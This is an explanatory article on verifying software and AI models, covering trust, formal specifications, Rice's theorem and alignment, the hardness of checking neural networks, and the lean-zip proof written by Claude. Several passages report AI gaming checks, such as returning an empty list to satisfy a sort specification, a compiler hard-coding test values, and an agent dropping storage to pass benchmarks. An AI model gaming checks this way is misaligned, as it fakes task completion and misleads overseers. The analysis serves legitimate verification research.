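# Checking AI code and AI models for trustworthiness: formal specifications, automated checks and their limits

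## What trustworthiness means and how a program can be checked for it

Software verification is the part of computer science concerned with establishing, mechanically where possible, that a program does what it should. Its tools range from test suites to machine-checked mathematical proofs. All of them are automated validators, meaning programs that check whether another program has some property. They work on source code, on the compiled code that a processor runs and, more recently, on AI models. These are trained systems, such as neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers, called weights, set by training rather than by a programmer. A validator can check whether a system is trustworthy only if someone has first defined trustworthiness in terms a machine can check. People disagree about how much of the word's meaning such a definition captures, and the answer differs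 a good deal between kinds of system.

Interest in checking programs for trustworthiness has grown as AI models write more code. Google reported in early 2025 that AI models wrote more than 30% of its software from descriptions in ordinary language (cited in Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding*).

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* begins its analysis by distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. People can trust a swindler who doesn't deserve it, and they may fail to trust an honest stranger who does. A survey of users can therefore measure how much people trust a program, but somebody has to examine the program to learn whether it is trustworthy.

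Most philosophers hold that trusting someone means relying on them plus something more, but they disagree about what else is needed. Annette Baier thought it was goodwill. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) gives the example of Kant, who kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. Critics reply that we trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well. Katherine Hawley argued instead that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to follow through. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes her example of a shelf, which does not betray anyone if it gives way under a vase. One counterexample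 to her account, from Andrew Kirton, is a shipwrecked sailor who trusted his rescuers to disregard their duty to save the officers first, and who felt betrayed when they followed it.

If Baier is right, a check of source code can establish at most that people may rely on a program in some stated respect, since nothing in the code obviously corresponds to goodwill. On Hawley's account, a check might establish more, because acting in accordance with one's commitment is enough for trustworthiness in a given respect, whatever the motive, and a published specification looks rather like a commitment. Arguably, though, the commitment is the supplier's rather than the program's.

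### The engineers' list

Engineers have mostly avoided that argument and divided trustworthiness into separate properties. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020), a computer scientist at Columbia University, traces this practice to a 1999 report of the US National Academies, *Trust in Cyberspace*, and to the "Trustworthy Computing" memo that Bill Gates sent to Microsoft's employees in January 2002. A Microsoft white paper from that time based trustworthiness on security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. According to Wing, the word had come to mean six overlapping properties by 2020, and AI systems required at least seven more.

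| Where the property comes from | Property | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy computing | Reliability | Whether the system does what it should |
| | Safety | Whether it avoids causing harm |
| | Security | How open it is to attack |
| | Privacy | Whether it protects people's identities and data |
| | Availability | Whether it is running when someone needs it |
| | Usability | Whether people can use it without difficulty |
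| Added for AI | Accuracy | How well it does on data outside its training and test sets |
| | Robustness | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| | Fairness | Whether its outcomes are free of bias |
| | Accountability | Who or what bears responsibility for an outcome |
| | Transparency | Whether an outsider can see how it reached an outcome |
| | Explainability | Whether an explanation that people understand can justify the outcome |
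| | Ethics | Whether its makers gathered the data ethically, and whether others will use the results ethically |

Wing leaves the list open for properties not yet identified, and governments have since drawn up their own lists. The entries are of very different kinds. An engineer can measure availability with a clock. Robustness relates inputs to outputs, so it is a fact about the program alone. Accountability concerns the people and institutions around the program, and the entry on ethics concerns how people collected the data and how they will use the results. An engineer can't check either of these just by reading the code or the weights.

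The properties can also conflict. Wing gives the example of a developer who accepts a less accurate system to get a fairer one, and notes that some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible. Calling a system "trustworthy" overall would require a rule for weighing the properties, which the list does not provide. Wing also concedes that transparency and ethics may never have a mathematical definition, and concludes that verification of AI systems "will be limited to what can be formalized". In a longer version of the article, Wing (2021) adds that law, policy and social norms might provide a setting in which a narrower question has a formal answer. For example, a rule that forbids lenders to consider an applicant's religion turns one small part of fairness into a question about which inputs a program reads.

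### Proving that a system satisfies a property

A formal specification is a statement in a mathematical language of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a formal model of a system (a mathematical description of it) satisfies a formal specification. The usual notation is

M ⊨ P

which reads "M satisfies P". In Wing's example M is a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to keep out of each other's way, and P is the property that it never deadlocks. A deadlock occurs when, say, one part holds lock A and waits for lock B while another holds B and waits for A, so that both wait for ever. P is a claim about every order in which the parts might take their turns. A proof covers all of those orders at once. If the property fails, the attempt may instead turn up a counterexample, a particular sequence of steps that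 ends in deadlock, and a programmer can use it to repair the program.

Few programs run alone, so verifiers often add a formal model of the environment, E, and prove E, M ⊨ P. If M is a device driver, E might describe the operating system that calls it, and the result then holds only for operating systems that behave as E describes. For a self-driving car, E would have to cover traffic, roads and pedestrians, which are much harder to model.

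Wing's own proposal concerns AI models, for which she writes

D, M ⊨ P

where M is now the trained system and D stands for data. Part of D is data at hand, which the developers use for training and testing. The rest is unseen data, the inputs that the AI model will meet once people use it. Handling unseen data is the whole purpose of an AI model, and nobody can list it in advance, so the verifier has to state assumptions about it, for instance that future inputs will follow a certain probability distribution. Demanding that P hold for every conceivable distribution would be asking too much. A company that trains a recruiting tool on one population of applicants would like it to be fair on future populations as well, and Wing suggests proving fairness for the original dataset and for all datasets "similar" to it. Everything then hangs on the formal definition of similar.

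Wing points out that the reasoning can be circular, because the assumptions about unseen data may well be the same ones used to build the AI model. If they are wrong, the model makes errors and the proof also stops applying. She suggests checking D independently with statistical tools, or starting with a description of D small enough for a person to inspect and refining it step by step. Either would help, but a proof about unseen data still holds only if future data resemble a description written beforehand.

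Whether a property is desirable depends on the task as well as the data. An AI model that picks out cars on the road should still recognise a car with a dented side, but Wing notes that a model used for quality control in a car factory should not ignore dents.

Wing's claim that AI models are "inherently probabilistic", so that proofs about them need the mathematics of probability, seems somewhat overstated. A network with fixed weights normally computes a definite function of its input, and some useful properties of that function do not involve probability. One example is that no slight change to a particular photograph alters its label. Probability becomes hard to avoid when the property concerns a whole population of inputs, as accuracy and many forms of fairness do.

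### Testing, static analysis and proof

Validators use different methods, including proof and testing, and a pass from some is stronger evidence than a pass from others. Testing means running the program on selected inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A failed test is conclusive and gives the programmer a specific case to investigate, but a pass covers only the inputs tried. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Bursuc and colleagues mention Shellshock, a security hole in the widely used Bash command shell that went undiscovered for 25 years.

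Static analysis examines a program without running it. One common technique tracks the range of values that each variable could hold. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10, and the program computes y = x − x and then divides 100 by y + 1. Subtracting one range from the other gives −10 to 10 for y, and so −9 to 11 for y + 1. That range includes zero, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. But y is always 0, so the division is harmless. The analyser has over-approximated, meaning that it has allowed for more behaviour than the program can show. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) explains that designers accept occasional false warnings because if no error occurs in the larger set of behaviours, none occurs in the real set. Other analysers only look for bugs, and may miss some because they ignore part of the program's behaviour.

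A proof covers all inputs by reasoning about them in general. In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI model writes the proof and the assistant checks each step. Tools such as Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver. The obstacle has always been the labour of writing proofs, and AI is removing it. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and had them write both the program and its proof. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks typically needed fewer than 100 lines of code. These results are from September 2025, and AI models have advanced a long way since.

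A validator is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every system that has it. Either is trivial to achieve alone. Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* gives the example of a bank that rejects every card payment, which is sound because it lets no fraud through, but its cards are useless. A bank that accepts every payment is complete, since it approves all the legitimate ones. Rice's theorem implies that no validator can be both sound and complete for sufficiently interesting properties of programs, so designers have to choose between sometimes approving systems that lack the property and sometimes rejecting systems that have it.

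A test suite whose expected answers are right is complete, because every correct program passes it, but it is not sound, because some faulty programs pass too. A sound static analyser instead rejects some correct programs, as it did with the harmless division. A validator that approves only programs with a valid proof is sound if the proof checker has no faults, but it rejects any correct program for which nobody has found a proof.

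Meyer thinks it is generally better to give up some completeness than to miss errors, but warns that "false alarms kill an analyzer" because programmers stop reading its output. According to *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, if the false alarm rate were 5% on a program of a few hundred thousand lines, showing by hand that no error is possible would take several person-years. Incomplete tools can also behave erratically. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (2022) reports that giving an analyser more precise information about a program's inputs sometimes prevents it from proving what it could prove before.

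Whether an analyser is sound or complete depends on the property being checked, which matters when a supplier calls a tool sound. Meyer gives the example of an analyser that looks for dead code, meaning code that can never run, and wrongly marks a live passage as dead. If the analyser is meant to warn programmers about untidy code, this is a false alarm, and the analyser is merely incomplete. The same mistake makes it unsound if a compiler uses its results to decide what to delete, because the compiler will remove code that the program needs.

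### A specification that an empty list can satisfy

Sorting shows how a flawless proof can establish very little. Let f be a program that takes a list of numbers and returns a list, and let the specification require the output to be in ascending order:

for every list l, Sorted(f(l))

where a list is sorted if no element is larger than the one after it. Now let f ignore its input and always return the empty list. An empty list has no elements, so it has no pair of neighbours in the wrong order, so it is sorted. The program satisfies the specification for every input, and a proof assistant will accept the proof, correctly. Given 3, 1, 2, the program returns nothing.

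What the specification lacks is any link between output and input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) supplies the link by requiring two things of a sorting program:

for every list l, Permutation(f(l), l) and Sorted(f(l))

The output must be a permutation, or rearrangement, of the input. The cheat now fails on every input except the empty list. On the list 3, 1, 2, for example, it fails because 3 occurs once in the input and not at all in the output. The permutation condition alone would be just as weak, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it.

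Even the word "rearrangement" must be defined carefully, because the definition has to account for how often each number occurs. Requiring only that every number in either list also occur in the other is enough for lists without repeats, but for the input 2, 1, 2 it would allow the output 1, 2, which has lost an element.

*Specifications in Practice*, a set of course notes for Lean, proves that insertion sort meets its full specification. Insertion sort takes off the first element of a list, sorts the rest and puts that element back in its proper place. The proof first shows that inserting a number into a sorted list keeps the list sorted and adds that number without losing or duplicating any other. It then uses induction: the method sorts the empty list correctly, and if it sorts the remainder of a list correctly, the facts about insertion imply that it sorts the whole list correctly. The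 method therefore works for lists of any length. Lean checks every step of the proof, which doesn't rely on testing examples.

The repaired specification still sets no limit on time or memory. A program that tried every possible rearrangement until it found a sorted one would satisfy it, but for a list of 20 different numbers it might have to try 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. Whether that matters depends on what people want the program for.

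AI models do find such gaps. In one of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks, the specification was meant to describe a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, but it was incomplete, and an AI model met it by returning the empty list. The team also inspected a random sample of solutions that had passed the proof checker, five for each language and source of tasks. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. These percentages do not carry over to industrial software, because the sample was small and the team deliberately kept flawed specifications in its collection.

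### What lies outside the proof

Bursuc and colleagues also had to guard against a cruder trick. Dafny and Verus let a programmer instruct the verifier to assume something without proof. If the assumption is "false", anything follows from it, so the verifier will accept any program against any specification. The team's scripts rejected solutions that used this instruction. Legitimate proofs also rest on assumptions. The trusted base of a proof is everything it assumes to be correct without proof, typically the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime (the support code that runs alongside a program) and the hardware.

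The seL4 microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, consists of 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 lines of assembler, the low-level notation closest to what the processor executes. The paper *seL4* reports a machine-checked proof that the C code conforms to an abstract specification, assuming that the compiler, assembler code, hardware and boot code are correct. The boot code, which prepares the machine before the kernel takes over, is about 1,200 lines long, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

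Those 1,200 lines lie beyond the verification boundary, the line between code that a proof covers and code that it does not. Code beyond the boundary belongs to the trusted base only if the proof depends on it. An application that runs on seL4 is also outside the boundary, but the kernel's proof does not depend on the application behaving well, whereas a fault in the boot code could invalidate the proof's starting conditions. Andronick reports in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that the boundary has moved, because seL4's proofs now extend to the binary, the compiled code itself, which removes the C compiler from the trusted base. Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on seL4, accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to confirm them by means other than proof.

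Andronick complains that the word "verified" is overloaded, and compares verified systems by the strength of the properties, the distance between formal model and reality, and the assumptions. Put as questions, they apply to any system that somebody presents as proved correct, fair or safe:

1. Is the property the right one? "The output is in ascending order" was true of the program that returned an empty list, and it was not what anybody wanted from a sorting program.
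2. Does the formal model match the real thing? In mathematics the sum of two positive whole numbers is always larger than either, but a processor that adds two large 64-bit numbers can overflow and produce a smaller one. Dafny's default integers are the mathematical kind, while Verus has to deal with the machine's, which is one reason Bursuc and colleagues give for the lower success rate in Verus.
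3. What does the proof take for granted? For insertion sort in Lean the answer includes Lean's own proof checker and, once somebody compiles the program and runs it, the compiler and the processor.

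## Why no program can decide whether every other program is safe

Nobody can write a universal validator, a program that reads any other program and correctly returns "safe" or "unsafe", however fast computers become. The proof is short and builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly for every program and input.

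### A program that does the opposite

To keep the argument concrete, call a program safe if it never deletes the user's files. Suppose somebody has written a universal validator, V. Given the text of any program, V stops after a finite time, returns "safe" or "unsafe", and is always right. Anyone who has V can then write a program D that works as follows:

1. D obtains a copy of its own text.
2. D runs V, whose code it contains, on that text.
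3. If V returns "safe", D deletes the user's files. If V returns "unsafe", D stops without doing anything.

If V returns "safe" for D, then D deletes the files, so V is wrong. If V returns "unsafe", D does no harm, so V is wrong again. V can return only these two verdicts, and both are wrong, which contradicts the assumption that V is always right.

A program can produce its own text, as step 1 requires, without having to be longer than itself. Programmers have long written programs, known as quines, that print their own source code. A quine stores a template of the program with a gap in it, and fills the gap with the template. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that on an ordinary computer D could instead copy the part of memory that holds its code.

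The same construction limits validators that sometimes return "unknown" or never finish. Let V be such a validator, and let D delete files only if V returns "safe" for D. If V is sound, it cannot return "safe" for D, because D would then delete files and be unsafe. D therefore never deletes anything, which makes it a safe program that V fails to approve. The same argument applies to every sound validator, and anyone with the validator's code can write the corresponding D. Adding D to a list of approved exceptions fixes only that case, because the validator with the longer list is a new program, and the construction produces another safe program that it fails to approve.

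### Rice's theorem

D is a contrived program, and deleting files is only one kind of harm. A theorem published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 extends the result to almost every question about what programs do. It treats a program as computing a function from inputs to outputs, with no output for inputs on which the program runs for ever. An action such as deleting a file counts as an output. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states the theorem for any set P of computable functions that is non-trivial, meaning that it contains at least one computable function but not all of them. No algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether the function that x computes belongs to such a set.

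The theorem applies to what a program does, not how it is written. It does not cover Gumbau Mezquita's example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. Checking whether the source code contains a certain command is just as easy. But two programs with very different texts can compute the same function, so facts about the text are often a poor guide to safety.

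A validator that could correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe could also decide whether any program stops on a given input. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved that no program can solve it. For any program A and input w, we can write a program B that first simulates A on w, without affecting real files, and then deletes the user's files. If A stops on w, B deletes the files and is unsafe. If A runs forever, B never reaches the deletion and is safe. Classifying B correctly would therefore reveal whether A stops on w.

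For other properties, the proof replaces the deletion with a different function. If A never stops, B computes the function that has no outputs. Exactly one of these two functions must have property P, so that whether B has P depends on whether A stops. Melo and colleagues' sketch of the proof omits this requirement. Their machine is supposed to compute one function if the simulation ends and another if it does not, but if the simulation never ends, the machine never gets to the second function. Gumbau Mezquita's version avoids this mistake, and the theorem itself has been secure for seventy years.

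### From safe programs to aligned AI

Several recent papers apply the theorem to alignment, the question of whether an AI system does what people intend. Melo and colleagues imagine a judge program, J(i, o), that returns "true" if o is an acceptable output for input i. An AI system is aligned if J returns "true" for its output on every input. If some systems are aligned and others are not, alignment in this sense is a non-trivial property of what a system computes, and no algorithm can decide it for arbitrary systems. The judge amounts to a formal specification of everything people want, so the result would hold even if that specification were complete. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they are restating established theorems.

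Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into a successor, and asks whether an algorithm could tell if a safe program's successor will also be safe. The relevant property of a program is that its successor is safe if and only if the program is. If some programs have this property and others lack it, and if programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike, Rice's theorem applies again, so no algorithm can decide which programs have the property.

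From this he infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but that doesn't follow. The theorem rules out an algorithm that predicts the outcome for every program. Someone might still prove that a particular rule of change preserves a particular property, for instance because the rule never touches the code the property depends on. Gumbau Mezquita himself notes that the theorem may no longer apply if a system can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes.

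### Neural networks and transformers

Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited time and memory, but real computers have finite memory. A machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, so a program that is still running after 2ᴹ steps has repeated a state and will never stop. In theory, this makes it possible to decide whether any program on that machine halts, but even a million bits give 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, too many to check in practice. An ordinary neural network always stops, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) accepts that Rice's theorem doesn't cover language models with finite numerical precision and a fixed context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

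One could therefore check such a network by trying every input. But for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, at one byte per pixel, the number of possible inputs has 1,889 digits. Known results give little reason to expect a cleverer method that always works in reasonable time.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. These units can perform logical operations. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − x turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. By combining such steps, a network can evaluate any formula of true-or-false logic. Deciding whether any input makes the network output 1 then amounts to deciding whether any assignment of truth values makes the formula true, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence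 for a yes answer, which here is an input that makes the network output 1. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, credits the result for ReLU networks to Katz and colleagues, who published it in 2017. According to Agarwal, it holds even when the specification consists of linear inequalities and the inputs are confined to a bounded region. The problem is hard because there are so many cases. Once we fix which units are on (z above zero) and which are off, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but 50 units can be on or off in about 10¹⁵ combinations. Practical tools skip most combinations for many networks, as a later section describes.

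*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses the same link with logic to turn any formula into a system that is safe on every input exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. Checking safety is therefore coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete in which a "no" answer can be confirmed quickly, here by a single harmful input. Yao assumes that the system is flexible enough to represent such formulas and that "safe" means harmless on every possible input. Yao also argues from cryptography that a system can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find.

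The paper extends the hardness result to systems that may fail at some tolerated rate, if that rate is below the system's smallest possible nonzero failure rate. For a formula with m variables, the smallest nonzero rate is one input in 2ᵐ, so a tolerance below it permits no failures. Yao nevertheless concludes that verifying a rate of one failure in a billion, a standard suited to aviation, is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. This seems backwards, because the threshold falls as variables are added. With 100 variables it is about 10⁻³⁰, far below one in a billion, so the theorem does not apply. A few billion random tests could give good evidence about a one-in-a-billion failure rate, if the tests resemble actual use.

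Most large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let the calculation at one position in a text draw on other positions. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified kind in which attention selects only the position with the highest score. They asked whether a given transformer of this kind accepts at least one input. Many safety questions take this form if "accept" stands for "do the forbidden thing". They proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the input. No fast method can exist for such problems, and this conclusion, unlike the similar one usually drawn from NP-completeness, doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture.

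The proof relies on the fact that small transformers can count. Suppose a text is divided into blocks numbered in binary from 0000, 0001, 0010 up to 1111. At the end of each block, attention can select the end of the previous one, and the network can check bit by bit that the number has gone up by one. With N bits, a text that passes this check must contain 2ᴺ blocks. Bergsträßer and colleagues then joined many such texts, like the rows of a table, and used attention to compare each entry with the one above it, which is the most recent entry with the same number. A text that passes all the checks can record a complete run of a computer with exponentially large memory.

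Some of the resulting transformers accept no text shorter than 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, although their size grows only polynomially with n. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols. No deployed AI model could read such a text, so the hardness result depends on allowing inputs of any length. The result still holds when numerical precision is limited to a fixed number of bits per value.

Other assumptions about attention and arithmetic change the answer. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves the problem undecidable for one class of transformers and decidable for another. In the table, NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, meaning that a computer can check the evidence for a yes answer in exponential time.

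| Kind of transformer | Numerical precision | Deciding whether it accepts any input | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention selects one position | Fixed | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| The same, but attention selects only among earlier positions and settles ties in favour of the earliest | Fixed | In NEXPTIME | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Attention averages over positions, and the codes for position repeat periodically | Fixed | In NEXPTIME | *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* |
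| Attention averages over positions, with no codes for position | Finite, but with no upper limit | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues, cited by Bergsträßer and colleagues |

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that transformers with the usual averaging kind of attention can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem would apply to them. But the proof needs idealisations, such as attention scores that scale with the logarithm of the input's length. Capping the input's length makes verification decidable again, though still hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as largely out of reach of the tools that work on simpler networks, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that researchers have done little work on verifying them.

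Agarwal also argues from the limits of testing. Suppose a program contains a number θ, outputs 1 for every input between 0 and 1 that exceeds θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Versions with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a validator that tests no input in that range cannot distinguish them. This argument is correct for validators that only test the program, but Agarwal applies it to every fast validator. It fails for a validator that reads the program, which can look up θ and compare it with 0.05. Similarly, the proof that insertion sort works covers infinitely many lists without testing any.

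Agarwal's experiment is weak evidence for the same reason as a single analyser's false alarm. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region, and applied a sound validator that tracks ranges of values from layer to layer. The validator certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive for the largest ones. However, the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may be false for the whole region. Exact methods can also easily handle a network of this size.

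### What the theorems leave possible

Großmann lists the difficulty of verification among five reasons why nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use. The others include the limits of monitoring and the imperfect targets used in training. He says the complexity results describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but he thinks worst-case analysis is appropriate for anyone who wants general guarantees.

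The theorems show that a general procedure, one that works for every system, is either impossible or hopelessly slow. They imply much less about a general guarantee, one that covers every situation a single system might meet. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular program needs only the guarantee. The same distinction limits Yao's defence of worst-case analysis. Yao argues that a capable AI system will search out the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail, so good average performance is not reassuring. That is a good reason to want a proof about every input, but it doesn't show that the proof will be hard to find for the system in question. It would show that only if the system, or the process that trained it, tended to produce designs that resist analysis.

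A validator can also stay sound by returning "unknown" when it cannot decide, but it will then reject some safe programs. Rice's theorem does not establish how often this must happen. With ordinary code, the programmer can often prevent it by writing the code more simply. For example, the analyser that warned about dividing by y + 1, where y = x − x, would have raised no alarm if the programmer had written y = 0.

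Advocates of provably safe AI generalise this to answer the whole argument. They say nobody has to verify arbitrary software if engineers design their software for verification from the start. The proof assistants Lean and Rocq already take a similar approach. They normally accept a recursive function only if they can establish that it always stops, which is easy for insertion sort because each step works on a shorter list. Whoever writes a program can also supply a proof with it. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is routine and takes time roughly in proportion to its length, and Rice's theorem does not prevent it. The program D would have no valid proof, so the checker would reject it.

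### What designing for verification costs

Melo and colleagues propose this kind of approach for AI, starting from a finite set of components with proved properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Above all, they want systems that are certain to halt. A single pass through an ordinary network always halts, but a language model generates text until it produces an end marker, and it might never produce one. Developers therefore cap the number of steps. Running the model in a loop as an agent removes the guarantee again unless the loop is also capped. A system that must stop after a set time is less capable at long tasks. Melo and colleagues stress that halting does not make a system aligned. It makes the question of whether the system is aligned decidable, but the obvious method must still try 2ᴸ cases for an input of L bits.

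They also describe a way to avoid checking the network at all. The judge J examines each output before anyone sees it, and if J disapproves, the system substitutes a harmless stock answer that J is known to accept. Every output people see then satisfies J, whatever the network does. In one of their examples, people want to read an image classifier's output as a probability, so the system clips the number to guarantee that it lies between 0 and 1.

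The filter makes the system slower, and stock answers make it less useful. The filter also checks outputs one at a time, but Großmann cites work showing that individually safe answers can add up to harmful information. Writing J is trivial if it only has to check that an output is between 0 and 1, but nobody has written a program that correctly determines whether medical advice is harmful. Melo and colleagues call defining J the main practical difficulty.

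Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the problem. Questions about any one finite machine are decidable, though often intractable, but a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in all finite structures. A system that kept changing its own design would need a guarantee covering whichever finite machine it became next. The objection carries some weight for systems that modify themselves without restriction, but little for an engineer with one design to check. Even statements about infinitely many finite cases sometimes have short proofs, as the one about lists of every length does.

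His survey of ways around the limit is more useful, because he states what each one gives up. A monitor written in a simple, decidable language can block unsafe actions, but the system can then take only actions that the language can describe. A planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead is easier to check but cannot account for anything later. If a system must attach a proof of safety to each action, the checker stays fast, but it will reject safe actions whose proofs are too long or that nobody has managed to prove safe.

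## A compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct

Many programs compress data with zlib, a library written in C. It uses the DEFLATE format, which replaces a repeated passage with a reference to an earlier copy and gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. In February 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, had Anthropic's AI model Claude convert zlib to Lean and prove the result correct. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so Claude could write the code and its proofs in the same language. Claude had no special training in theorem proving, and Morrison gave it little guidance.

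Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean implementation of zlib's format, including DEFLATE.
2. This version passed the original library's test suite.
3. Claude proved theorems about the code.
4. Work began on a faster version, together with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one.

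De Moura recommends using the last step more widely, because a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one.

Lean-zip is de Moura's main example in his case for making proof the normal way to check software. AI models write code much faster than people can review it, and review was never very reliable. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users, survived two years of review. Testing has a further weakness when an AI model writes the code, because the model may fit its program to the tests. De Moura's example is a C compiler that AI agents built in two weeks, which hard-codes values to pass its test suite. A proof covers every input, so he concludes that it "cannot be gamed". But a program can have a valid proof and still not do what was intended, like the sorting program that returned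 an empty list, and lean-zip's main theorem also leaves room for this.

### The round-trip theorem

In simplified notation, the theorem is

for every d and ℓ, if size(d) < 1024³, then decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok d

Here d is any sequence of bytes, and ℓ is the compression level, a number that sets how much work the program does to save space. The condition requires d to be smaller than one gigabyte (1024 × 1024 × 1024 bytes). On the right-hand side, "ok" followed by d means that decompression ends without an error and returns the original data, byte for byte.

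The size limit comes from the proof method and has little to do with compression. Claude's proof uses "fuel", a counter that goes down at each step so that Lean can verify that the process ends, and Claude picked a limit low enough for the proof to go through. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. The theorem does not apply to a two-gigabyte video, although de Moura's slides *Lean* (2026) present the code as proved "for every possible input".

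The theorem would hold, and be easy to prove, even if compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged. But compress would then save no space, and its output would not be in zlib's format, so programs that expect that format could not read it. The theorem also doesn't restrict what decompress does with a file that compress did not produce, such as a damaged file or one that an attacker has constructed.

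Requiring compress to make every file smaller would not help, because no program can do that and still recover the originals. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty file, so at least two files would have the same compressed version, and decompress could return only one of them. A specification could limit how much a file may grow, but finding out whether the program saves space on real files requires measurement.

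The format is easier to specify. Senjak (2018), a doctoral thesis, formalizes the DEFLATE standard in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. It also proves that a compression algorithm is the inverse of decompression, the first such proof as far as Senjak knew. With a formal standard, one can require that compress always produces valid DEFLATE, which rules out the program that merely copies its input. Nobody can prove that the formal version matches the official standard, because the official one is in English, so Senjak tested the formal version instead.

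De Moura also reports round-trip proofs in lean-zip for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, a related format that wraps the same kind of data differently. These proofs have the same gap as the main theorem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by the verification researcher Kiran Gopinathan, also lists proofs about the variable-length codes and about CRC32, a checksum that detects damaged files, but these concern individual components. De Moura's evidence that the whole program behaves like zlib is the test suite.

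Users also need to know which functions the theorems cover. An early README for the package, *lean-zip* by kim-em (Morrison's account name), describes it as a set of bindings, which let a Lean program call the C versions of zlib and a second compression library. The round-trip theorem does not apply to those calls.

AI agents have since made the Lean code much faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after every change. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports a benchmark in which lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust implementation took 5.77 seconds. Other highly optimised libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory. This is a good use of a partial specification, since agents can try risky optimisations without losing anyone's data. But an agent rewarded only for speed and a valid proof would do best to stop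 compressing. Lorica describes a similar case in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests.

### A hundred million attempts to break it

In April 2026 Gopinathan tested lean-zip by fuzzing, automatically running a program on many generated inputs to try to make it fail. He removed the theorems, the documentation and the bindings to C zlib, and gave the rest to a Claude agent. He did not tell the agent that the code came with proofs, in case that made it give up early.

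The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six functions of the library: extracting ZIP, tar and tar.gz archives, decompressing gzip and raw DEFLATE, and compressing. It supplied 359 files as starting points and wrote 48 more by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. It also used tools that detect memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, which attackers can often exploit to take control of a program.

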